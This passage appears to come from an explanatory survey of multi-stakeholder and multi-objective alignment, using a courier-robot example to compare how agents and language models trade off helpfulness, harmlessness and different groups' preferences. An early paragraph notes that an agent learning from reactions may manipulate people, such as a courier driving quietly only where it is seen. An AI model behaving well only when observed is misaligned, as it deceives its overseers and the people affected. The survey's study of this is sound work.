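It seems safer to separate noticing that someone is unhappy from working out why, as *TRACE* (2026) does for conversations with AI agents. Harland and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an agent could check its explanation with the user and learn from occasions when the same thing happened and nobody minded. If the resident slept through three slow deliveries without complaint, slowness is probably not what bothers him. Van Riemsdijk and co-authors go further and propose a dialogue in which the agent and its user look for the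 cause of a mismatch together. Such a dialogue takes more effort from the user than a frown, but far less than thousands of comparisons.

Another problem with learning directly from reactions is that the agent may manipulate people. Tsoi and colleagues warn that an agent can do this with the same ability it uses to improve someone's state of mind. For example, a courier rewarded for calm faces might learn to drive quietly only where people can see it.

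### Harm first, correction afterwards

Even when the agent reads a user's reaction correctly, the harm that caused it has already happened. The living-room robot has to run over the cat's tail before it learns that the user minds. Harland and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this and recommend predicting preferences as well as possible beforehand and offering explanations and reparations afterwards. For harms that nobody can repair, such as knocking over a pedestrian, a designer should rule out the dangerous policies in advance.

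Frequent switching can itself cause harm. The 2023 agent can change policy mid-run, but a stored policy may work as intended only if the agent finishes it. In the living room, a robot can push the table aside and then put it back without penalty. If the cat's owner gets upset while the table is out of place, the robot might never put it back under its new policy. A courier that switched halfway down the street could also leave some parcels undelivered.

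To avoid this, the agent could finish the current run before switching, except in an emergency, and wait for several similar reactions before making a large change. But the person who complained would then have to put up with the old policy for longer.

### When several people share the agent

*Adaptive Alignment* claims to support multiple users, but its agent serves them one at a time. When a new user arrives, the agent stores the previous user's preferred policy and loads or creates a profile for the new one. That would suit a car with several drivers, but not a courier whose stakeholders are all affected by the same run. Vamplew and colleagues cite the apology agent as an example of steering and separately describe individual utilities inside a system utility, but they don't explain how a reaction should affect either kind of utility. The rest of this section therefore extends these papers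 with an argument they neither propose nor test.

When an agent serves one user, displeasure suggests that it has the user's preferences wrong, but an agent that serves several users may displease some of them even if it knows their preferences perfectly. On the mixed street, the GGF selects B, which gives everyone 5. The shop would get 9.1 from A and the resident would get 8.4 from C, so both have a reason to be displeased every day.

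If the robot chooses its policy based on people's reactions, whoever is present controls it. The shop owner loads the parcels each morning and can frown at the robot until it runs policy A. That policy gives the resident a utility of 1.9, but the robot never sees his reaction because he is awake behind closed curtains.

The result would be better if the robot could see both the shop and the resident. The shop would complain after each quiet day and the resident after each loud one, so the robot would alternate between A and C. Average utilities would be 6.35 for the shop, 5.75 for the office and 5.15 for the resident. The GGF of these averages is 5.45, higher than B's 5.00. But the robot would alternate this way only if both complained equally readily, and the resident's utility would still be 1.9 on every loud day.

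In the two-level design, a person's reaction should change only that person's $u_i$, and the agent should then recompute the system utility. Suppose the shop owner's complaint raises the shop's weight on speed from 0.9 to 1. The shop's utilities become 10 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C, and the GGF becomes 3.79, 5.00 and 4.44. The robot has taken the complaint into account, but it still runs B because B has the highest GGF. The same kind of calculation led it to switch policies when the resident took a day job.

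This doesn't remove the advantage of being present. The 2024 framework gives an unknown user default preferences, which the agent can update from the average preferences of its users. On the mixed street, speed and quiet have equal weight on average. If the robot assumes equal weights for a resident it has never seen, it will run A, as it did when he took the day job, but this time he gets only 1.9. A designer could avoid this by asking every stakeholder for starting weights and not treating silence as consent.

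Updating after every frown can also backfire when the policy is a compromise. Suppose the robot runs B and applies the 2024 formula, with the same settings as before, to the shop and the resident. After one frown from each, B is still the best policy under the GGF. After two from each, their recorded weights on speed are about 0.80 and 0.23, and C scores 5.07 to B's 5.00. The robot therefore switches to C, which is slower, even though the shop frowned because deliveries were slow.

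A better rule would compare each reaction with what the agent should have expected. The robot already knows that B gives the shop much less than A would, so it learns nothing new when the shop complains mildly about a day on B. It would learn much more from a complaint about a day on A.

Such a rule would still not stop strategic misreporting. The office prefers C to B, and it could get C by faking a wince at the noise as easily as by exaggerating on a form.

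### Who may trigger a switch

Only a stakeholder, or someone they have chosen to represent them, should be able to change that stakeholder's $u_i$. The GGF weights affect how the robot treats everyone, so changing them should require a decision by the group or by someone answerable to it. Anyone in danger should be able to stop the robot, but stopping it should not entitle them to choose its next policy.

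*A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a more deliberate procedure for a recommender system at Pinterest. Varying a run-time parameter produces a family of policies, and stakeholders compare the results before choosing one to run. The residents of a street could choose their welfare function in a similar way, while their individual preferences changed more often than that function.

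The question is harder in care settings. *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, 2026) gives the example of a caregiver who wants a patient to exercise more and a patient who resists. The caregiver knows more about the treatment, but the patient has to live with the decision. Civit plans a robot that explains its decisions and lets users correct its assumptions about them. It could also warn users how a change would affect future decisions and wait for them to confirm it. Civit has not yet run the user studies.

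People can contest a switch only if they know about it, and *DoubleAgents* (2025) offers a simple model for a record. Its agent logs a short summary of each change a user makes to its plans. For the courier, an entry might read: "Tuesday. Shop owner complained, apparently about speed. Shop's weight on speed raised from 0.9 to 1. GGF now 3.79 for A, 5.00 for B and 4.44 for C. No change of policy."

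The shop owner could use this entry to point out that the complaint was about a damaged parcel, and the resident could see that the shop had not got its way by complaining. The log should include complaints that changed nothing, because otherwise nobody could check whether the robot treats similar complaints alike. It should probably not include video of people's faces, or times that show neighbours when somebody is at home.

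People also need a way to undo a change. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that an update after feedback may help, make no difference or introduce new failures, and that the user has to judge whether to keep it. With a shared robot, undoing a change should mean restoring one person's earlier $u_i$ and recomputing the system utility, because restoring the earlier policy could also cancel changes other people had made since.

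## A language model for groups that weigh the same objectives differently

The courier's problem also arises with language models, on a larger scale. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and reward models score the finished answer on objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Groups of users weigh these objectives differently, and a developer can't train and store a copy of a large model for every weighting. Since 2023, researchers have found several ways to steer a model between objectives at run time, and a 2025 method builds on one of them to serve several groups at once.

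### Averaging parameters

The simplest way is to fine-tune one copy of the model for each objective and average the copies. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start every copy from the same pre-trained model. If $\theta_i$ is the list of parameters of the copy trained on reward $i$, the blended model has the parameters

$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\theta_i$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The developer trains $N$ copies, one per objective, and anyone can then choose new values of $\lambda_i$ without further training. The usual alternative is to train a separate model for each weighted sum of the rewards, which takes many more runs.

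Averaging the copies' parameters won't necessarily work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues work from the hypothesis that, on every reward, a blend scores at least the weighted average of the scores of the copies it combines. If one copy scores 6 on helpfulness and the other 2, an equal blend should score at least 4.

They tested this on LLaMA-7b with news and Reddit summaries, using one reward for completeness and one for factuality. The blends scored above the straight line between the two copies' scores. Their trade-offs were about as good as those of models trained separately for each weighting. The area between each method's results and an ideal point, where lower is better, was 0.367 for blending and 0.340 for separate training on news, and 1.176 for blending and 1.186 for separate training on Reddit.

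The shared starting point matters because, as Rame and colleagues note, the hypothesis does not hold for networks trained from scratch. This may be why LEMUR's equal blend of two running policies did so badly.

Even a shared start does not guarantee that blending parameters will work well. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove that for the usual training objective there are cases where no blend is optimal. They illustrate the problem with a part of a language model that multiplies two matrices together. Reversing the sign of both matrices leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but averaging the original matrices with the reversed ones gives zero. Fine-tuning is unlikely to reverse signs like this, so the example is consistent with the good results on summaries.

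### Combining probabilities

Shi and colleagues propose combining the models' outputs instead. Their method, multi-objective decoding or MOD, also needs one specialised model per objective. At each step, it chooses the token $s$ that maximises

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i(s\mid \text{text so far})^{w_i}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability that model $i$ gives the token and $w_i$ is the preference weight on objective $i$.

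Suppose a helpful model and a harmless model give these probabilities for the first token of an answer:

| Token | Helpful model | Harmless model | Product, weights (0.5, 0.5) | Product, weights (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Perhaps | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Sorry | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

With equal weights, MOD selects "Perhaps", which is not the most probable option under either model but has a reasonably high probability under both. With most of the weight on helpfulness, it selects "Sure". Averaging the probabilities equally would instead favour "Sorry", whose average probability is 0.35.

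The product comes from the way developers fine-tune these models. They usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. For a prompt $x$ and a complete answer $y$, the best policy for reward $R_i$ is

$$\pi_i(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R_i(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_i(x)}$$

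Here $Z_i(x)$ makes the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1. Now raise each policy to the power $w_i$ and multiply. Since the weights sum to 1, the result is

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\sum_i w_iR_i(x,y)/\beta}}{\prod_i Z_i(x)^{w_i}}$$

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the product is proportional to the best policy for the weighted reward $\sum_i w_iR_i$, even though nobody has computed that reward or trained a model on it.

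This derivation assumes each specialised model is optimal for its own reward, and it applies to complete answers. Nobody can compare all possible answers, so MOD applies the formula one token at a time, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge may reduce quality.

In a test with LLaMA2-7B and equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of parameter averaging. MOD did worse than separate training when balancing harmlessness against humour, but separate training takes more compute. However, MOD requires the developer to run all the specialised models at once.

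MOD can combine models of different sizes if they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a coding model with two larger models, one trained for safety and one for general quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the combination scored 45.1 on a coding test, up from 41.7 for the coding model alone, and its toxicity score fell from 5 to 0.58. With nearly equal weights, it scored 22.0 on the coding test, lower than any of the three models alone.

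MOD also accepts negative weights, which reverse an objective without further training. In a safety test, changing the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness from (1, 0) to (5, −4) lowered the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −14.88. At (5, −4), the model gave enthusiastic advice about burning down a house. A developer who lets users set the weights therefore has to limit the range they can choose from.

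### Training one model on many weightings

A third way is to train one model that takes the weights as an input, as the preference-conditioned networks that steer simulated robots do. *Conditional Language Policy* (2024) trains a model on many weightings and reports that it outperformed earlier methods on two summarisation datasets. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), the 2024 method feeds the weights into the model's attention layers, which relate each token to the others. A simpler variant writes the weights into the prompt.

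Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues argue in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* that existing methods either take too much compute to train or do not steer the model enough. A comparison from 2026 supports the second criticism. Karouzos and Aletras (2026) introduce LambdaMix in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. LambdaMix adds one adapter (a small set of extra parameters) per objective to a frozen model. As in parameter averaging, the preference weights determine how much of each adapter the model uses. But LambdaMix trains the adapters together, drawing new preference weights during training and using them both to mix the adapters and to combine the rewards.

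Karouzos and Aletras tested it on three tasks with two objectives each. In the first, a model had to be helpful and harmless. In the second, it had to solve maths problems while following formatting instructions. In the third, it had to rewrite comments to hide clues about the writer, such as age or occupation, while keeping the wording. The table gives hypervolume for some of the models they tested. LambdaMix normally rescales each reward across a group of sampled answers, so the table also has a column for a version that doesn't.

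| Task and base model | LambdaMix | Without rescaling | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.776 (weights in the prompt) |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.810 | 0.759 | 0.695 (five separate models) |
| Maths, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.890 | 0.898 | 0.830 (five separate models) |
| Maths, Olmo 3 7B | 0.529 | 0.514 | 0.558 (routing between adapters) |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.386 | 0.438 | 0.429 (routing between adapters) |
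| Rewriting, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.446 | 0.455 | 0.441 (five separate models) |

With all four base models, LambdaMix had a higher hypervolume on the first two tasks than every method that averages or merges separately trained parameters. Parameter averaging kept up with separate training in 2023, but training the adapters together now seems to work better. LambdaMix also used fewer sampled answers in training. It used 32,000, which is half as many as averaging two separately trained adapters and a fifth as many as training five separate models.

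The larger difference was in how much each model responded to the weights. On Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weights moved LambdaMix's average helpfulness score by 1.93 and its harmlessness score by 1.98. For the model given the weights in its prompt, the scores moved by only 0.30 and 0.38, so a group that asked it for more caution would hardly notice a change.

This result counts against the prompt variant of *Conditional Language Policy*, but Karouzos and Aletras did not test the variant that feeds weights into the attention layers. They also did not compare LambdaMix with MOD, so their experiment does not show which is better.

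They also tested which part of the training makes the model responsive. When they varied the adapter mixture but always rewarded an equal balance, helpfulness changed by only 0.12. When they varied the rewards but always trained with an equal mixture, it changed by 0.14. Training apparently has to pair each mixture with its matching rewards, much as the walking robots had to be trained under the preferences people requested.

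Steering is less reliable for a single answer than on average. When asked about manipulative marketing, LambdaMix scored 10.6 on harmlessness with all the weight on harmlessness, 5.8 with equal weights and 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness. The answer with equal weights should have scored higher than the one with all the weight on helpfulness.

### Groups with their own weights and their own p

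All these methods require someone to supply the weights. In private chats, each user can have their own weights, so nobody has to combine them. People need to compromise when the same weights have to serve everybody, as in the default for users the developer knows nothing about, or in a model that writes notices for a whole town.

Nuoya Xiong and Aarti Singh address this case in *Projection Optimization*. All the groups share the same reward models, so they agree on how helpful or harmless an answer is. Each group $n$ has its own weights $\alpha_i^{(n)}$ and its own exponent $p_n$, and values a vector $\mathbf{v}$ of rewards at

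$$U_n(\mathbf{v})=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i^{(n)}\,v_i^{\,p_n}\Big)^{1/p_n}$$

This is a weighted p-mean, but it combines one group's objectives, whereas the portfolio for the maternal health programme used p-means to combine different people's utilities. The exponent represents how willing a group is to accept a bad result on one objective in return for a good result on another.

Two groups with the same weights can therefore disagree. Suppose two offices on the courier's mixed street both give speed and quiet equal weight, but one has $p=1$ and the other has $p=-1$:

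| Policy | Return (speed, quiet) | Utility with $p=1$ | Utility with $p=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | 5.50 | 1.82 |
| B | (5, 5) | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| C | (3, 9) | 6.00 | 4.50 |

The first office prefers C and the second prefers B. A questionnaire covering only how important speed and quiet are would not distinguish the two offices.

This method comes closest to the two-level proposal among the methods for language models described here. The objectives are qualities of an answer, each group has its own utility function over them, and a further rule combines the groups. However, its stakeholders are groups rather than individual people.

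### Why the product formula is not enough

MOD cannot simply use a group's weights when its utility is non-linear. Suppose first that utility applies to each answer separately, as under ESR. The best policy is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{U(R_1,\dots,R_m)/\beta}$$

To calculate this from the specialised models, one would have to recover each reward from its model:

$$R_i(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_i(x)$$

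The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. In a weighted sum, it adds the same amount to every answer's score, so it cannot change which answer is best, but it can in a non-linear utility.

Suppose two answers have first terms of (1, −1) and (−0.5, 0.5), and a group cares only about the lower of the two rewards. If both last terms are 0, the second answer is better, because its lower reward is −0.5 and the first answer's is −1. If the last terms are 0 and 3, the rewards become (1, 2) and (−0.5, 3.5), and the first answer is better. Finding out which case applies would require calculating $Z_i(x)$, which means adding up a term for every answer the model could give.

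Under SER, utility applies to average rewards. If the utility is concave, the best policy maximises some weighted sum of the rewards, so MOD could produce it given the right weights. But these weights, unlike the group's own $\alpha_i$, depend on the average rewards of the best policy, which nobody knows until they have found that policy.

### Aiming at a target set

Xiong and Singh find the policy by solving a series of linear problems. They first choose a level of utility $c$ and define a target set, which contains every reward vector that would give the group at least that much:

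$$W=\{\mathbf{v}: U(\mathbf{v})\ge c\}$$

The aim is then to bring the model's average rewards into this set, or as close to it as possible. In each round, the algorithm finds the point in the set nearest to the current average. The difference between the two gives each objective's shortfall, and the algorithm sets the linear weights for the next round in proportion to these shortfalls. If the average is 3 short on harmlessness and 1 short on helpfulness, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

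The courier can illustrate a simplified version. Suppose a stakeholder judges its record by the worse objective and wants at least 5.5 on both speed and quiet. No single policy manages this. The robot starts with A:

| Round | Policy | Average so far | What falls short | Weight for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (10, 1) | Quiet, by 4.5 | All on quiet |
| 2 | C | (6.5, 5) | Quiet, by 0.5 | All on quiet |
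| 3 | C | (5.33, 6.33) | Speed, by 0.17 | All on speed |
| 4 | A | (6.5, 5) | Quiet, by 0.5 | All on quiet |
| 5 | C | (5.8, 5.8) | Nothing | – |

After five rounds the average is inside the target set, although in each round the robot chose only the best policy for a linear utility. The robot has also found the mixture of 40% A and 60% C that maximises the GGF.

Xiong and Singh prove that their method has sublinear regret, which means that its average error per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

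The same procedure suits language models because every round needs only a policy for a weighted sum of rewards. *Projection Optimization* builds this policy by combining models already trained on the individual objectives, so it needs almost no further training. If a group changes its weights or its exponent, the algorithm recalculates. According to Xiong and Singh, the only earlier method for non-linear utilities required retraining after each such change.

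Unlike the courier, a language model may also not have to alternate between extremes. The KL penalty makes the model's behaviour change gradually with the weights, so in theory one well-chosen set of weights can be enough.

Because the method uses average rewards, it can serve a group well overall but badly on particular prompts. For example, a model could meet a target for harmlessness by answering cooking questions very cautiously and medical questions carelessly. The developer could reduce this risk by giving medical questions a separate objective, but would then have to train another specialised model.

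Another approach adjusts the weights while the model is writing. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates new weights for each block of text to raise the lowest reward. This took less than 4.5% longer than other controlled-decoding methods. In a test with up to ten objectives, each a value, right or duty, the method always did better on the lowest reward than equal weights, though both did worse as the number of objectives grew. The method protects the objective with the lowest reward rather than the worst-off group, so it would still need a rule for combining different people's preferences.

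### Consensus, or the smallest total shortfall

Each group has its own target set, and Xiong and Singh propose two ways to combine them. In the first, consensus, the algorithm targets rewards that lie in all the sets, or gets as close to their intersection as it can if the model cannot reach it. The second measures the distance to each group's set separately and minimises a malfare function of those distances, which combines people's losses as a welfare function combines their gains.

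Suppose the shop and the resident on the mixed street each want a utility of 6, and both have $p=1$. The shop gets this only if the robot runs A on at least 43.6% of days and C on the rest. The resident gets it only if A runs on at most 36.9% of days. The intersection of their target sets contains points such as (6, 6), but the robot can't reach any of them.

| Rule | Days on A | Shop's utility | Resident's utility |
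|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 39.8% | 5.79 | 5.81 |
| Smallest sum of distances | 36.9% | 5.63 | 6.00 |
| Smallest largest distance | 40.0% | 5.80 | 5.80 |

Consensus divides the shortfall almost equally here. Minimising the sum of distances puts all of it on the shop, because the shop loses less than the resident gains from each day moved from A to C. Minimising the largest distance divides it exactly equally.

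The two approaches also treat group size differently. Suppose nine shops have the same target. Consensus gives the same result as with one shop, because repeating a target set doesn't change the intersection. If every shop's distance counts in the sum, the robot runs A on 43.6% of days, which gives the shops their full 6 and the resident 5.56. Consensus protects a small group from being outnumbered, but it also gives a group of one as much influence as a group of a thousand.

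The rule also gives groups a reason to ask for too much. If the shop demands 7 instead of 6, consensus raises the share of days on A to 47.7%. The shop's utility rises from 5.79 to 6.22 and the resident's falls from 5.81 to 5.30. Somebody other than the groups should therefore decide how much utility each can reasonably claim, because the algorithm can't make that decision about fairness.

Xiong and Singh's experiments test only the consensus version, with two groups that the researchers constructed. The malfare version is supported only by theory. The experiments can show whether the algorithm finds a compromise between the utilities it receives, but not whether real communities have utilities of this form or would accept the result.

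### Inferring weights from what people report

The developer first needs each group's weights. In Xiong and Singh's approach, people compare answers on one objective at a time, which is easier than making an overall judgment. Shapira, Xiong and Singh explain in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* that a logistic model can then estimate the weights based on which objective people choose to report on. This assumes that people comment on what matters most to them.

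How often people mention an objective plausibly reflects the weight they give it, but they can only comment on differences they see. Suppose a group gives harmlessness a weight of 0.7, but the two answers differ in harmlessness in only 10% of comparisons. In the other 90%, both answers are safe and people report on helpfulness. If people mention harmlessness in 70% of the comparisons where it differs, it makes up only 7% of their reports. A developer who set the weight equal to this frequency would set it at 0.07.

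A model that accounted for how much the answers differ on each objective could correct much of this error, and choosing comparisons where the answers differ on every objective would also help. Neither would correct for people's habit of mentioning whatever is easiest to judge. A spelling mistake takes a second to notice, while checking a medical claim may take an hour, so reports about spelling could outnumber reports about accuracy even in a group that cares far more about accuracy.

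A group could also exploit the method, for example by mentioning harmlessness in every comparison to gain more influence over it. The developer can roughly check the inferred weights by asking people directly what matters to them, as PRISM does.

The exponent $p$ is harder still to infer. If one person accepts a slightly less helpful answer for a large gain in safety, the choice fits many combinations of weights and exponents. To tell these combinations apart, a developer needs comparisons at several levels of safety, for example when the answers are already fairly safe and when they are dangerous. Shapira and colleagues have studied how many past decisions are needed to learn a weighted $p$-mean.

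### When the scores are not comparable

A weighted p-mean also requires the rewards for different objectives to be on comparable scales, which reward models trained on comparisons do not guarantee. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to the scores of all the answers to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, but unless $p=1$, it can change which answer a group's p-mean selects. Most p-means also make sense only for positive scores, so the negative scores common in reward models must be transformed first.

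The effect of standardising rewards in LambdaMix, which means rescaling each reward across a group of sampled answers, depended on the task and the model. Standardising improved hypervolume for all four models on helpfulness and harmlessness. On maths, it helped two models and hurt the other two. For Qwen3-4B, hypervolume was 0.656 with standardising and 0.737 without. On rewriting, it hurt both models that Karouzos and Aletras tested.

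They suggest that this happens because, when all the sampled answers follow the instructions almost equally well, rescaling turns tiny differences between them into large ones. An objective on which the answers barely differ can then count as much as one on which they differ greatly. Karouzos and Aletras point out that, as a result, training need not maximise any fixed weighted sum of the original rewards.

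The meaning of a weight of 0.7 therefore depends on how the scores are scaled. If a developer estimated a group's weights from raw scores and then used them in a model trained on rescaled scores, the model's answers would reflect a preference that nobody had expressed. The developer should at least use the same scale throughout, and then show each group sample answers to check that the weights suit them.

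### One reward for each group

Other methods give each group a single reward, so they do not need to weigh objectives. MaxMin-RLHF clusters people by their comparisons, learns a reward model for each cluster, and trains one policy to maximise the lowest group reward. Park and colleagues' method (2024) also learns separate rewards, then combines them by their sum or by leximin, which maximises the lowest reward, then the next lowest, and so on. Each group's reward corresponds to the value of $u_i$ in the two-level proposal, but the reward model does not separate the group's view of helpfulness from its view of harmlessness.

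As with LEMUR's separate reward models, the groups don't have to agree on what the objectives mean, but every new group needs its own reward model. If an existing group's preferences change, a designer has to collect new comparisons and retrain both that group's reward model and the policy, instead of changing a few weights.

Separate rewards are also harder to put on one scale. Suppose the reward model for the resident in the courier example is 2 points too high for every policy. Comparing policies would not reveal the error, because it is the same for all of them. With correct rewards, a rule that maximises the lowest reward runs A on 40% of days and gives the shop and the resident 5.8 each. With the error, it runs A on 57% of days, and the resident's true reward falls to 4.72. Shared reward models can also contain constant errors, but an error in one of them affects every group that cares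 about that objective, so it is not hidden in a single group's reward.

Shapira and colleagues describe another method that needs no groups. It learns a collection of reward functions from everyone's pooled comparisons. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, 70% of the reward functions should score it higher. A system can then draw one of the resulting policies at random for each answer, or show people several answers. This preserves minority views without asking anyone which group they belong to. But showing several answers works only if people can choose separately, and a random draw may not satisfy someone who asks a question only once and gets the wrong answer.

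### Use by developers

Neither Xiong and Singh nor Shapira and colleagues report that any developer has deployed a language model that combines groups' utilities in these ways. Shapira and colleagues describe algorithms, guarantees and experiments. Some research on steering comes from companies that build large models. For example, most of the team behind *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* worked at Google DeepMind or Google, but publishing a method doesn't show that a company uses it in a product.

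A developer deploying such a system would have to decide which settings to allow. Karouzos and Aletras warn that users could lower the weight on harmlessness, and recommend testing the settings for harmful answers and restricting them where necessary. With several groups, the developer could impose a minimum level of harmlessness before computing any compromise. The groups would then negotiate only over answers that meet the minimum, and whoever set it would have more influence over the most dangerous questions than any of the groups.
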